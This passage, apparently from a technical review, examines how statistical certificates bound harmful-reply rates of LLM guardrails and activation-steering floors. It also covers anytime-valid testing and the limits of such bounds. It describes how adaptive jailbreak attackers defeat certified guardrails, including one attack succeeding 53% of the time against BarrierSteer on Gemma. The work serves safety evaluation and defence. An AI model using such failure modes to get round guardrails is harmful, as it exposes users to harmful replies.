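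The guardrail gives every reply a risk between 0 and 1. The developer runs the system on n prompts from a chosen population, calculates the average risk and chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the bound will be wrong. The method then calculates an upper bound in two ways and uses the lower result. The inequalities in Kang and colleagues' proof limit the average risk over the population, although they write their theorem as if it limited the risk of a single reply.

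The calculation is simplest when no test fails. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the upper bound:

r = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If none of 3,000 prompts produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of tests of this size would contain no failures. With three failures, C-SafeGen's formula gives a bound of about 0.3%.

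A service that handled a million such prompts a day could still produce 1,000 harmful replies a day without contradicting this result. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million prompts without a failure. The prompts also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 scenarios each worded 30 ways, and all versions of a scenario always pass or fail together, the test has only 100 independent results and the bound is about 3%.

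The bound also weakens when a developer uses the same data to choose the edit and to test it. Suppose a developer tries ten floor thresholds on the same 3,000 prompts and picks one that had no failures. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developer can divide the 5% chance of error among the ten thresholds, which raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.18%. Kang and colleagues use this kind of correction to find a set of settings that all meet a chosen limit. In their experiments, every setting they tested stayed below the limit of 10% risk.

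The certificate also depends on how well the guardrail detects harm. Kang and colleagues use a guardrail both to reject claims and to define the risk, so any harm it misses is neither blocked nor counted. If the guardrail catches only half of harmful replies, a 0.1% bound on flagged replies allows a true rate of 0.2%.

### Checking the results before the test ends

Developers usually look at a test's results before it is over. If they look repeatedly and stop when the numbers are favourable, an ordinary 95% interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this problem for experiments that intervene on a model's internals. It uses anytime-valid intervals, which have at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every stage of the test simultaneously.

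Asiaee gives a simple version and a more efficient one. The simple version divides the 5% error allowance among the possible stopping points. After 3,000 tests, its margin is 5.8 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 points for a similar interval that is valid only if the results are checked once, at the end. Both margins are wide because neither accounts for how much the results vary.

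The efficient version imagines a gambler who bets against a candidate failure rate m. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each test multiplies the total by

1 + λ(B − m)

where B is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the result. If m is the true rate, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Once it does, the developer can rule out m.

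If the gambler always bets λ = −½, the largest negative bet in Asiaee's settings, each success multiplies the total by 1 + m/2. After 3,000 successes and no failures, the total exceeds 20 for every m above 0.2%. The developer can therefore stop at any time and get a bound only twice as high as one from a single look at the end.

Asiaee tested the method on claims about how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Restoring the activations of 13 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) recovered about 97% of the behaviour on average. The betting method needed 102 prompts to certify that the true average was at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,875.

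The result depends on the interventions as well as the inputs. In an experiment with a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee cut one layer from 512 units to 256 and checked how often the smaller network agreed with the original after the same internal change to both. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped for its value on another image, the networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and the method certified agreement above 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. Similarly, a certificate for adding a vector at a strength of 4 would not cover a strength of 8.

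Testers can also search for failures without biasing the estimate. Asiaee lets them choose some interventions that look likely to fail, then gives those results less weight to correct for the oversampling. The same correction would work for prompts. If jailbreaks make up 1% of a service's traffic but 31% of a test, each jailbreak result should count about one thirty-first as much as it would in an unweighted average. In Asiaee's digit experiment, this approach was better for finding failures than for certifying a system that already worked well. In one case, certification took 131 tests instead of 64.

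### When users adapt or the context changes

A user who wants a harmful reply changes the prompt after each refusal and concentrates on whatever seems to work, rather than drawing prompts at random from the test population. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that one prompt in a thousand always gets a harmful reply, and an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it. Even if every prompt failed independently with a probability of 0.1%, an attacker with 700 attempts would have about a 50% chance of success.

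The standard attacks never succeeded against BarrierSteer on Gemma, so a certificate based on a large random sample of them would have bounded their success rate near zero. That bound would not have applied to the adaptive attack, which succeeded 53% of the time.

If the population changes, a developer who can limit the size of the change can still give a bound, though a looser one. For example, if no prompt is more than 20 times as common in the new population as in the old one, a bound of 0.1% becomes at most 2%. The old test provides no bound for prompts that could never have appeared in the old population, such as a newly invented jailbreak. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of query and new attack strategies may invalidate their certificate.

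Ordinary changes of context can do the same without an attacker. A test on English prompts does not certify replies in Swahili, where the same floor may act on far more of the text. Regular testing on fresh samples of real traffic would help, but each result applies only to the period and users sampled.

### Is a bounded projection worth having?

A floor or clamp guarantees that p stays at or above τ at the edited layer for every prompt, including adversarial ones, as long as the software runs correctly. No statistical test can give this guarantee. The developer can check p after the edit at every token, and a value below τ means the software has a fault. Limiting p can also make testing easier. After a clamp, the next layer always receives the same value along v, so the developer doesn't need to test how that layer responds to other values. The value can vary again after that layer.

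There is also evidence that such limits can help in practice. Lu and colleagues' floor substantially reduced harmful replies in the jailbreak tests. They also conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant role, which is a reason to enforce a limit at run time.

Sceptics can reply that none of this shows the limit makes a model safer. A floor controls one direction out of thousands. In Lu and colleagues' three models, all the directions they found for differences between personas explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations during ordinary chat. An attacker can still exploit the rest of the activation. Gemma's replies to code show that even without an attacker, a model can satisfy a limit and still produce the wrong text.

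Successful steering doesn't show how the model normally reaches its answer either, because the edit may work through a different route. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which pushing an activation past a threshold along a steering direction must flip the model's answer, wherever the activation started. This guarantee holds only if the activations meet strict assumptions about how far apart the two classes lie. The paper treats such effects as spurious pathways, since the flip can occur even if the model ordinarily reaches its answer in another way. As a partial check, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* rescales the steering vector to the size of a change that occurs naturally between two prompts and tests whether it still works.

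No published proof seems to connect a limit on one projection of a large language model's activations to the safety of its text, so the limit alone guarantees nothing about harm. A developer can still use the limit in a safety argument by stating it as a fact about activations and measuring how the failure rate changes when it is switched on. If failures fall on fresh prompts from the intended population, and fall further as the threshold becomes stricter, the developer has good evidence that the direction matters for that population. This evidence doesn't cover an attacker who uses other kinds of prompts. The limit still applies to those prompts, but it may or may not help.
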